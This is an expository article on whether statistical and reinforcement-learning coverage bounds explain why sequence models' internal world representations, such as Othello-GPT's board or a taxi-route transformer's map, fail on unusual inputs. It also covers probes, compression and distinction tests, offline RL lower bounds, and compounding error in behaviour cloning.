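# Does coverage theory explain why sequence models' world representations break on unusual inputs?

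## How a sequence model's internal picture of a board or map is tested

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Language models are the best-known kind, but researchers also train sequence models on lists of chess moves, driving directions and other records of processes with strict rules. The model receives only the list, not the chessboard or street map that determines which entries are legal. Even so, the numbers inside a trained model often encode the board position or the car's location. Such information about the hidden situation that produced the sequence is called a world representation.

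Sequence models' world representations often fail on unusual inputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. Its directions were almost always legal until detours forced the car off its usual path. Coverage theory, a body of results from statistics and reinforcement learning, offers a natural explanation. It bounds a learner's error on new inputs by how well the training data covered similar inputs. Whether the theory explains such failures depends on how researchers define and test for them.

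### Histories and states

Most of these models learn by next-token prediction. A token is one entry in the sequence, such as a move. Given the tokens s so far, the model assigns a probability m(a | s) to every possible next token a. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of −log m(a | s), where a is the token that came next in the data. The board does not appear in this formula. A perfect learner would reproduce how often each move follows each sequence in the training games, regardless of why the players chose it.

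A transformer, the usual architecture for sequence models, keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds to that vector. Part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. These vectors are the model's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from the board game Othello. It has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

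The exact sequence that the model has read is its history. The situation to which the history leads is the state. Take two openings in chess, with each move written as a starting square and a destination:

- g1f3, g8f6, b1c3
- b1c3, g8f6, g1f3

After either sequence of moves, White has developed both knights, Black has developed one, and it is Black's turn. Because both sequences lead to the same state, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other.

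An ordinary chess program treats the two knight openings as one position because it stores the board and discards the move order. A transformer can attend to the whole history. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this removes any built-in pressure to compress the history into a state. The paper's standard for adequate compression is the belief state, a summary of the history that predicts the entire future as well as the history itself does. Next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's activations form such a summary, since attention can retrieve an earlier token when it is needed for a later prediction. Whether a given model treats the two openings as one position therefore has to be measured.

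### Legal predictions, probes and interventions

The easiest measurement is the rate of legal predictions. Researchers give the model move histories from games outside the training set and check whether its most probable next token is a legal move each time. When trained on random legal games, Othello-GPT broke the rules in only 0.01% of cases. But a high score doesn't show how the model produces its answers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lookup table for tic-tac-toe, which could be perfectly accurate without containing anything one would call a model of the game.

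A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns to read the state from the activations inside the network. The researcher collects activations from many histories, labels each with the true state, trains the probe on some and scores it on the rest. The score needs a baseline, because even an untrained network preserves some trace of its input. Probes on a randomly initialised Othello-GPT get only about a quarter of the squares wrong, compared with about half for always guessing "empty". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions. A world representation counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the state from the raw input, and as "emergent" only if no such function could read it from the output.

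The result also depends on what the probe looks for. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT reach only about 75% accuracy, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got above 99% by labelling the same discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). Yuan and Søgaard (2025) have since found the board layout in seven other language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*).

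A successful probe shows that activations correlate with board states, and an intervention tests whether the link is causal. The researcher edits the activations until the probe decodes a different board, say with one disc flipped, and lets the rest of the network run. If the model uses this representation, its predicted moves should now be the legal ones on the edited board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues made the edit by gradient descent on the activations, while Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's direction. Both groups took the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits cut these errors from about 2.7 per case to about 0.1.

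### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that need no access to the model's activations. They treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states plus a rule that, given a state and a token, either returns the next state or rejects the token as illegal.

The tests rest on the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. In this automaton, histories that reach the same state share all their legal continuations, and any two different states have some continuation that is legal from one but not the other.

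The compression test takes two histories that reach the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that reach different states and compares the model's separating continuations, which it allows after one history but not the other, with the true ones. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that are also separating under the model, and precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are true ones.

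A trained network gives every token some probability, so "allows" needs a cut-off here. For taxi routes and Othello, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if every token in it gets more than 1% probability. To test compression, they sample 30 continuations from the model after one history, and the pair of histories scores zero if the model disallows any of them after the other history. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that any such threshold is ad hoc. They instead test soundness, which requires the move the model picks to be legal after every legal history. This test needs no threshold, and a single counterexample refutes soundness, but it does not detect legal moves that the model wrongly excludes.

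A model that fails the compression test must have allowed an illegal token or excluded a legal one at some point. That is an error under the rules, but it may be consistent with the training data. Expert players almost never make certain legal moves, and what they play in a position may depend on how they reached it. A model that predicted such games perfectly could therefore still fail the test, which matters for any comparison with coverage theory.

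### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's allowed next tokens exactly match the legal ones after every history, the model has recovered the whole automaton. Long continuations are worth testing because a very good but inexact match doesn't guarantee this. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how far such a model can be from recovering the automaton.

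The board has 7 columns and n rows. Players take turns dropping discs into columns until the board is full, and four in a row does not end the game. A move is a column number and is legal unless that column is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model could ignore its input and give every column a probability of 1/7 on every move.

Suppose n is 1,000, so each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs. The board then has 1,001⁷ possible states. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of these, or about 99.3%, so every move is legal in those states. A model with no information about the board therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

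Two boards may differ only in the first column, which holds 3 discs on one and 5 on the other. The shortest continuation that separates them is 996 discs in a row into that column, which fit on the first board but not the second. Tests of single next moves cannot detect this difference. The distinction test can, and it gives the uniform model zero recall for every pair of different states. The same model gets a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, including equivalent ones, so each test is of little use without the other.

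The effect also appears outside toy models. One of the taxi-route transformers scored 100% on compression when continuations were a single token and 50% when they were long. So a low next-token error, even a guaranteed one, does not establish that the model has the right state, because the error can also be low when the state rarely affects which moves are legal.

### Four things "brittle" can mean

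When researchers call a world representation brittle or incoherent, they may have any of four failures in mind.

The simplest test is whether the model predicts a move that the rules forbid. Checking this requires only the rules, but the rate of illegal moves depends heavily on which move histories the model is given. Some of the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games, but still lost badly to opponents that steered them towards an illegal move.

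Another possible sign that a model lacks a state is that probes cannot decode it, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found that linear probes for the digit in each cell of a Sudoku levelled off at 80% accuracy, although the model solved 97.5% of test puzzles. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, and overwriting the directions those probes found changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. The model did represent the state of the board, but organised it around the puzzle's constraints rather than the digit in each cell.

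Conversely, probes sometimes decode a state that the model does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers that predict nested brackets. Nesting depth and the distance between brackets were both decodable, yet removing the depth directions, or a few of the distance directions, barely changed the model's accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. The model may still use depth and distance indirectly, since further interventions suggested that they help to compute that link. These models had only two layers, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects, including activations that affected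 the answer even though probes could barely read them.

Finally, a model's representation of the state may not carry over to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained existing models further on small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the state, and examined how they generalised. This measures inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to pick when the data allow several. When they trained Othello models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task, but a new task could need the rest.

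Of the four failures, an illegal output is closest to what a coverage bound measures. If each prediction scores 1 when illegal and 0 when legal, the average score over the training distribution, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in training, is the model's illegal-move rate there. A coverage bound limits the illegal-move rate on the target distribution, where the model is tested or used, to the training rate multiplied by a factor. This factor reflects how much more often some inputs occur in the target distribution than in training, and the simplest choice is the largest ratio of target density to training density. The other failures fit less well. A probe's error could be bounded in the same way, but the bound would describe the probe rather than the model. An intervention can create activations that no history produces, so coverage of histories does not extend to them. Transfer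 to a new task depends on a function that exists only after further training.

### What would count as an explanation

The question is whether poor coverage explains why world representations break on unusual inputs or is only compatible with their breaking. Compatibility is easy to establish because a coverage bound is an upper limit on error. If the limit on the illegal-move rate works out at 300%, every model falls within it, including one that always fails. Poor coverage therefore removes a guarantee of success but does not by itself predict failure.

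If poor coverage explains the failures, they should be concentrated where coverage is poor, and they should shrink when experimenters improve coverage while holding the architecture and the amount of data fixed. If two architectures learn from identical data and only one of them breaks, coverage can't fully explain the failure. Experimenters also have to decide what to measure coverage over before they see the results. Almost every full-length test game is a move sequence that isn't in the training data, but many of its board states may be, so someone who chose the measure afterwards could call the same game covered or uncovered to fit the outcome.

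## What coverage bounds say about error on unfamiliar inputs

Coverage theory starts from one short inequality. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, so that P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of input x in training and at test. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more probable x is at test than in training. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on x, which can be any measure of error that never goes below zero, such as 1 for an illegal move and 0 for a legal one. The average loss at test is

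E_Q[ℓ] = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ (Q(x)/P(x)) · P(x) ℓ(x) ≤ C · Σ P(x) ℓ(x) = C · E_P[ℓ],

where C is the largest density ratio of any input. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) changes nothing, and replacing every ratio with the largest one can only raise the sum, because no term is negative. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of how to learn decisions from recorded data, use this change-of-distribution inequality to carry error estimates from the recorded data to new behaviour. If an input can occur at test but not in training, its ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

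### An example in which the bound is exact

Suppose a state has probability 0.001 in training and 0.05 at test, so its density ratio is 50, and no other state has a higher ratio. A model picks an illegal move in that state half the time and makes no other mistakes. Its average error is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 in training and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 at test. The test error is exactly 50 times the training error, the same factor as the density ratio.

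The bound is exact because every error falls where the density ratio is largest. If the model's average error of 0.0005 were spread evenly across all states, its test error would also be 0.0005, and the bound would be 50 times too high. Training may well concentrate errors in rare states, since mistakes in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data barely affect the training loss. But that is a claim about how models learn, which the inequality does not imply.

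An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative once C times the training error reaches 1. For Othello-GPT, with its illegal-move rate of 0.01%, that happens at a density ratio of 10,000. An infinite ratio on a few inputs does less damage than it might seem. When the loss is at most 1, one can apply the inequality to inputs with ratios up to some threshold t and assume the worst about the rest:

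E_Q[ℓ] ≤ t · E_P[ℓ] + Q(inputs with ratio above t).

If 1% of test inputs never occur in training and every other input is at most 50 times as likely in testing as in training, a training error of 0.0005 still limits the test error to 50 × 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.035.

The inequality also requires ℓ to be the same function under both distributions. This setting is called covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the correct answer to each stays the same. Legality meets this requirement because the rules of chess don't depend on who is playing. The probability of the next move may differ between the distributions, however. If the training games come from experts and the test games from beginners, they will play different moves in the same position. A bound on log loss would then need the density ratio of each history together with its next move.

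### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

In reinforcement learning, the target distribution depends on the learner's own behaviour. In each state, an agent uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed record of earlier actions, without trying any itself. If the new policy chooses different actions from those in the record, it will also reach different states.

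Rémi Munos introduced the concentrability coefficient in 2003 to measure how well the record covers those states. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) use a simplified version, C, which is the largest density ratio of any state and action, at any time step, under any policy. They prove that with a suitable class F of candidate functions, a standard algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples proportional to C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴), so doubling C doubles the data the guarantee requires. Here ε is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of the largest possible return, δ is the probability of failure, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

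Sometimes no data distribution covers every policy well. Suppose an agent has two actions and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states, and for each one there is a policy that always reaches it. No data distribution can give all of them a probability above 1 in 1,048,576, so the coefficient is at least 1,048,576. Chen and Jiang show that in trees like this, the number of samples required for learning grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the learner can choose the best possible data distribution.

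Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) assume much less coverage in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Their single-policy coefficient C⋆ is the largest density ratio under the optimal policy alone, though the same analysis works for any other policy one wants to match. C⋆ equals 1 when the data come from an expert who follows that policy, and it grows as the data contain fewer of the expert's choices.

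This weaker coverage is enough if the learner is pessimistic. When an action appears only a few times in the data, it can look better than it is by luck. A pessimistic algorithm therefore ranks actions by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by their average reward. It may miss a good action that is rare in the data, but it avoids being misled by a bad one. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for N samples the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C⋆/N) in general, and to 1/N when the data come almost entirely from the expert. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this coverage condition a much weaker assumption than coverage of all policies. The guarantee is only that the learner will find a policy about as good as the expert's, and its estimates may be badly wrong in states the expert avoids.

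A model of chess games has no reward to maximise, but the games used to test it still come from some policy, or way of choosing moves. The density ratio for that policy limits the model's illegal-move rate on those games. A small ratio for every policy would give a much stronger guarantee, because it would also limit the error when an opponent picks legal moves to cause a mistake.

### Coverage relative to a class of functions

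A density ratio takes no account of what the model can learn. It allows for errors in any pattern, including patterns that no function available to the learner could produce. Class-relative coverage allows only for errors that functions in the class can make. For a correct function f⋆ and a class F, it is the largest value, over all f in F, of

E_Q[(f − f⋆)²] / E_P[(f − f⋆)²].

Suppose a model can learn only functions of the form f(x) = wx, the correct function is w⋆x, and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in training and from 2 to 3 at test. The density ratio is infinite because no test input can occur in training. But the slope determines the function everywhere, so the error at x is always (w − w⋆)x. The mean squared error is therefore (w − w⋆)² times the average of x², which is 1/3 in training and 19/3 at test. The class-relative coefficient is the ratio of the test average to the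 training average, 19, so a mean squared error of 0.01 in training becomes exactly 0.19 at test.

The coefficient depends heavily on the function class. Adding an intercept, so that f(x) = wx + b, raises it to about 50. Adding a term v · max(0, x − 1), which bends the line at x = 1, makes it infinite. This term is zero throughout the training interval, so the training data cannot determine v, and a wrong v can make test predictions arbitrarily wrong. Neural networks contain many such terms. A transformer can represent many functions that agree on its training data and differ elsewhere, so its class-relative coefficient will often be infinite too. Getting a finite coefficient would require restricting the class to functions that training tends to produce, and that requires already knowing the learner's inductive bias.

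*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies kernel methods, which compare inputs through a fixed measure of similarity and penalise complicated functions. The paper's coverage constant depends jointly on the shift between training and test inputs, the similarity measure and the strength of the penalty. Even in these methods, which are simpler than sequence models, two learners with identical data can therefore have different coverage.

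Assuming only that the correct function is smooth helps less than assuming it is a straight line. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026), the guaranteed learning rate for smooth functions depends on the two distributions only through a transfer function that summarises their mismatch. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that extra smoothness cannot make up for a severe mismatch. An exponent γ (unrelated to the γ for later rewards) describes the mismatch. When γ is below 1, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than about n^(−γ) for n samples, however smooth the function is. At γ = 1/2, a hundred times more data reduces that error at most about tenfold.

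### When the model class is slightly wrong

A model class is well specified if it contains the correct function. Coverage then matters less than one would expect from the density ratio. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this case ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. It requires no knowledge of the target distribution and no extra weight on inputs that are common there. Its excess loss on the target distribution shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how precisely training and target data would determine the model's parameters. The density ratio does not appear in this expression and may be infinite. For f(x) = wx with Gaussian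 noise, the trace is 19 again, so the error from 2 to 3 shrinks in proportion to 19/n even with no training examples from that interval.

In its basic form, Ge and colleagues' theorem does not cover transformers, although next-token training is a form of maximum likelihood. The theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the training distribution determines every parameter. Transformers violate both assumptions, since different sets of weights can compute the same function. Ge and colleagues also suggest that large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, but a class flexible enough to contain the correct function will usually also contain functions that match it only on the training data.

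A small approximation error in the function class can lead to a much larger test error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies classes that do not contain the correct function but contain one that is close to it everywhere. Suppose the best function in the class is wrong by 0.1 on every input, so its squared error is 0.01 under any distribution. A rival function is wrong by 0.5 on a region that makes up 4% of the training data and correct elsewhere, so its training error is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If the rival's training error is even slightly lower, least-squares regression will choose it, and more data will not change the choice. If every test input then falls in that region, the density ratio is 25 and the test error is 0.25 instead of 0.01.

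Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, and prove that it can reach the full density ratio even with infinite data. Their algorithm, disagreement-based regression, avoids it by comparing each pair of functions only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially, then choosing the function with the smallest worst-case excess loss. In the example above, the two functions differ by at least 0.4 inside the region and only 0.1 outside it. A threshold of 0.3 therefore excludes the many inputs on which the rival was slightly better, and the rival loses. Both algorithms use the same data and function class, but only one fails. The failure therefore required both poor coverage and a training objective that favoured the wrong function.

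### A lower bound for offline value learning

Offline reinforcement learning is the clearest example of data coverage not being enough by itself. Many of its algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward expected after taking it. Each record in the data contains only a state, an action, the immediate reward and the next state, so the algorithm fits each value to the immediate reward plus its own current estimate of the next state's value.

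A method that learns from its own estimates can fail in ways that ordinary prediction does not. Jiang and Xie describe a known case in which the estimates diverge even though the data are unlimited, the fitting is exact, and a function class with a single parameter contains the right answer, a condition called realizability. Chen and Jiang's guarantee uses a stronger condition called completeness, which requires that applying the method's update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break completeness. Chen and Jiang conjectured that a condition beyond realizability was necessary, but they could not prove it.

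Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved them right by constructing a family of environments with two actions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and for every policy one of the two is correct. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, does badly in at least one of the environments. For a trillion states that is 10,000 samples, up to a constant factor, and the requirement grows without limit as S increases. For ordinary prediction with two candidate functions and a density ratio of 16, the number of samples required does not depend on S.

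The construction relies on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. They also prove that even when policies can generate all the data, the number of samples required grows with a power of S or exponentially in another quantity, such as the concentrability coefficient. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to complete trajectories from a single policy. In their example, the concentrability coefficient grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps, while the data needed to evaluate a policy grow exponentially.

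Jia and colleagues trace the difficulty to states that have the same value under every function in the class, even though the same action leads from them to different places. In a large environment, each state is likely to appear in the data at most once, so the data don't distinguish these states either, and the learner can do no better than treat them as one. The concentrability coefficient after merging such states determines how much data the learner needs, and it can be exponentially larger than the original coefficient.

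Good coverage of the true states is therefore of limited use to a learner whose representation confuses them. Chen and Jiang show that a class treating groups of states as identical is complete exactly when the states in each group give the same reward for each action and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Merging states is harmless under this condition, which closely resembles the Myhill–Nerode condition for equivalent histories.

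The lower bound does not transfer directly to next-token prediction, because a training sequence contains the correct next token at every position and the model never has to learn from its own estimates. For supervised problems like this, realizability is a sufficient condition on the class. Chen and Jiang also show that a learner that models how the environment behaves, instead of estimating values, needs only concentrability and realizability. A transformer that predicts the next token is closer to this kind of learner. The lower bound would matter more if researchers used a transformer's representation to learn values from recorded games, such as each side's chance of winning.

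### Histories, states and features

So far x has stood for any input. For a sequence model, x could be the exact history, the state that the history leads to, or the model's internal features. This choice can change whether a given dataset covers the test inputs.

This example uses cumulative Connect-4 with three columns and two rows. Half the training sequences are 1, 1, 2 and the other half are the single move 2. The third column stays empty, so we can write the resulting states as (2, 1) and (0, 1), the numbers of discs in the first two columns. We consider only the prediction at the end of each sequence, and every test sequence is either 2, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 2, 2. The table gives the coverage coefficient for each choice of input. The table's last two columns show class-relative coverage for functions that are linear in the named features.

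| Test sequence | Histories | States | Disc counts | Disc counts and last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | infinite | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | infinite | infinite | 4 | 4 |

The sequence 2, 1, 1 never occurs in training, but it leads to the state (2, 1), which half the training sequences reach, so the density ratio over states is 2. Coverage fails again if the model's features also record whether the last disc went into the first column, because that feature is never active in training. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 2 leads to (2, 2), a state that no training sequence reaches. But (2, 2) is the sum of the two training states, (2, 1) and (0, 1), so for a linear function the error at (2, 2) is the sum of the errors at those two states. The square of that error is at most four times the average squared error in training.

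The 4 is reassuring only if the correct function is linear in the disc counts, and legality is not linear. A disc in the second column is legal in both training states, and the linear function that fits this perfectly is the number of discs already in that column. At (2, 2) it gives 2, although the column is full and the correct answer is 0. This large test error does not contradict the bound, because the bound assumes linearity. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying linear guarantees to arbitrary deep-network features for the same reason.

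State coverage has a hidden assumption of its own. If history h leads to state s, its density ratio splits into two factors:

Q(h)/P(h) = (Q(s)/P(s)) × (Q(h | s)/P(h | s)).

State coverage controls only the first factor. The second factor compares how the training and test sequences arrive at the state, and in some problems it is always 1. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) discusses environments such as video games, where a small number of hidden states produce a huge number of screen images. Each image depends only on the current hidden state, however the player got there. The best achievable concentrability coefficient then grows with the number of hidden states, not the number of images.

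Lists of moves are different because they record the route. Jiang and Xie give an extreme example, an environment with one state and two actions. In the training data, actions are chosen at random, while the policy under test always chooses the same one. The density ratio for the state and action is 2 at every step, but for a history of 20 actions it is 2²⁰, more than a million.

A large second factor doesn't matter if the model makes the same predictions after every history that leads to the same state, which is what the compression test checks. State coverage can therefore guarantee low error for a model that already compresses histories into states, but it cannot explain why another model failed to do so. History coverage doesn't assume this compression, but it is uninformative for almost any collection of long sequences.

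### How a true bound can fall short as an explanation

The change-of-distribution inequality is a theorem, so no experiment can violate it. If a model's test error seems to exceed C times its training error, someone has underestimated C, used too small a sample or compared two different losses. An experiment can still show that the bound doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

The bound may be uninformative. Steier describes most guarantees in reinforcement learning as a product of factors, including one for coverage and one for the problem's complexity. A large coverage factor can make the guarantee too loose to be useful, even if the problem is simple.

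A model may also succeed where the bound gives no guarantee. The line fitted between 0 and 1 is still accurate between 2 and 3, where a bound based only on the density ratio guarantees nothing, and class-relative coverage explains why. In other cases, an agent succeeds because of what it finds out after training, which coverage of the training data does not measure. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents to choose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, using data from only one arm, which paid out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always chose that arm. An agent trained on a range of possible payouts for the unknown arm learned to try it at test time and keep whichever arm was better. This agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when the unknown arm was poor and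 clearly better when it was good.

Finally, the bound may concern the wrong loss. Jiang and Xie show that estimating a policy's average return can require coverage of only one direction in feature space, the average of the features that the policy encounters. Individual value estimates may still be wrong, with errors that cancel in the average. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) applies the word "coverage" to the trained model rather than to its training data. It proves that next-token training improves this kind of coverage, sometimes faster than it reduces log loss, but the model's coverage of the tasks of interest still depends on how well the training corpus covers them.

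For models of games, it matters whether error is measured by log loss or by the set of moves the model allows. Suppose the model gives illegal moves a total probability q after some history. Its log loss there exceeds the lowest possible value by at least −log(1 − q), which is at least q. Low excess log loss after a history therefore guarantees that illegal moves get little probability there.

Low log loss does not guarantee that a model gives legal moves enough probability. If players choose a legal move once in 1,000 games and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the average log loss rises by only about 0.006. If players never choose the move, excluding it does not raise the loss at all. A model with nearly perfect log loss on both the training and target distributions can therefore still fail the compression test.

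## How errors accumulate along a sequence

During training, a sequence model predicts each token from a history taken from the data. Even if it predicts badly, the next history contains the correct token. When the model generates a sequence, every token it picks becomes part of the history for its next prediction, so its mistakes change its later inputs.

Suppose that at every step the model has a 0.001 chance of generating a token that never follows the current history in training. Over 100 tokens, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After such a token, no training sequence begins with the model's history, so every later history has an infinite density ratio and the change-of-distribution inequality no longer limits the error.

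Language models can get worse after their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the earlier turns of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100, which kept the history length constant. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were the exception, with stable accuracy whatever the error rate.

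### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

Research on imitation learning examines how errors accumulate when an agent copies an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The state is the history, the action is the next token, and the expert is whatever process produced the training sequences.

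Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of small errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, in the states that the expert reaches, and let e be the average of eₜ over all steps. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the bound follows from considering the first disagreement:

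1. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert take the same actions and reach the same states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
2. From step t onwards there are T − t + 1 steps, and each can cost the learner at most 1 more than the expert.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σ eₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ eₜ = T²e.

For e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a maximum cost of 100. A learner can reach this bound if it makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers. Then e₁ = 0.1, so 10% of runs go wrong immediately and cost 100 each, for an average of 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the time steps, the sum in the third step of the derivation is only 5.05.

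The square appears only if the loss keeps growing after a mistake. If a researcher counts a route as failed once it contains an illegal turn, its loss is at most 1, and the bound is Te, or 0.1.

Errors can also compound without any unfamiliar input. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen that applies to a string of bits in which each bit should repeat the one before. A learner that miscopies one bit in 1,000 averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 bits if it always sees the correct previous bit. If it sees its own previous output instead, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, because after one slip it keeps copying the wrong bit. An illegal-move rate would not count those later copies as errors, since each move is checked against the board produced by the moves actually played.

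### Recovery and DAgger

A learner that can recover from mistakes does much better. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is at most uTe′, where e′ is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. They start with the learner choosing every action, then replace it with the expert one step at a time, beginning with the last step. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at that step.

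If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 3, and e′ is 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 0.3 instead of 10. If the expert can't repair mistakes, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. However, e and e′ measure error over different states. Behaviour cloning makes e small, but recordings of a careful driver may never show a car drifting off the road, so they provide little evidence about e′.

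DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is Ross and colleagues' method for making e′ small. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. It then runs that policy, and the expert labels each state the policy visits with the action to take there. These labels are added to the dataset, and a new policy is trained on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the dataset contains the learner's typical mistakes and how the expert would recover from them. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

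With enough data, roughly uT rounds suffice to produce a policy whose extra cost is at most uTe_N plus a constant. Here e_N is the lowest average loss any single policy in the class achieves over all the states collected. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss and is useful only if some policy in the class can imitate the expert in all those states. In a board game, a program that implements the rules could label any history with its legal moves, so expert labels for legality would be easy to obtain.

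### When log loss avoids growth with length

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that behaviour cloning can avoid growth with the horizon, the number of steps in a sequence, if it minimises log loss. In the form that Rohatgi and colleagues give, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of training sequences and |Π| is the number of candidate models. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution P and the model's distribution M, which is the sum of (√P(y) − √M(y))² over all complete sequences y. The length T does not appear. The log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so training is maximum likelihood over complete sequences.

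With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037. If each sequence gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls below the expert's by at most D, or about 0.061. This holds whether the sequences have 10 tokens or 10,000. If the expert has only one possible continuation for each prompt, at most 0.37% of the model's sequences differ anywhere from the expert's.

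This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. Ross and Bagnell took the error per step as given, whereas the newer theorem shows how far training with log loss can reduce the error over a whole sequence. The theorem bounds how often the model leaves the expert's path, but not how badly it performs after leaving.

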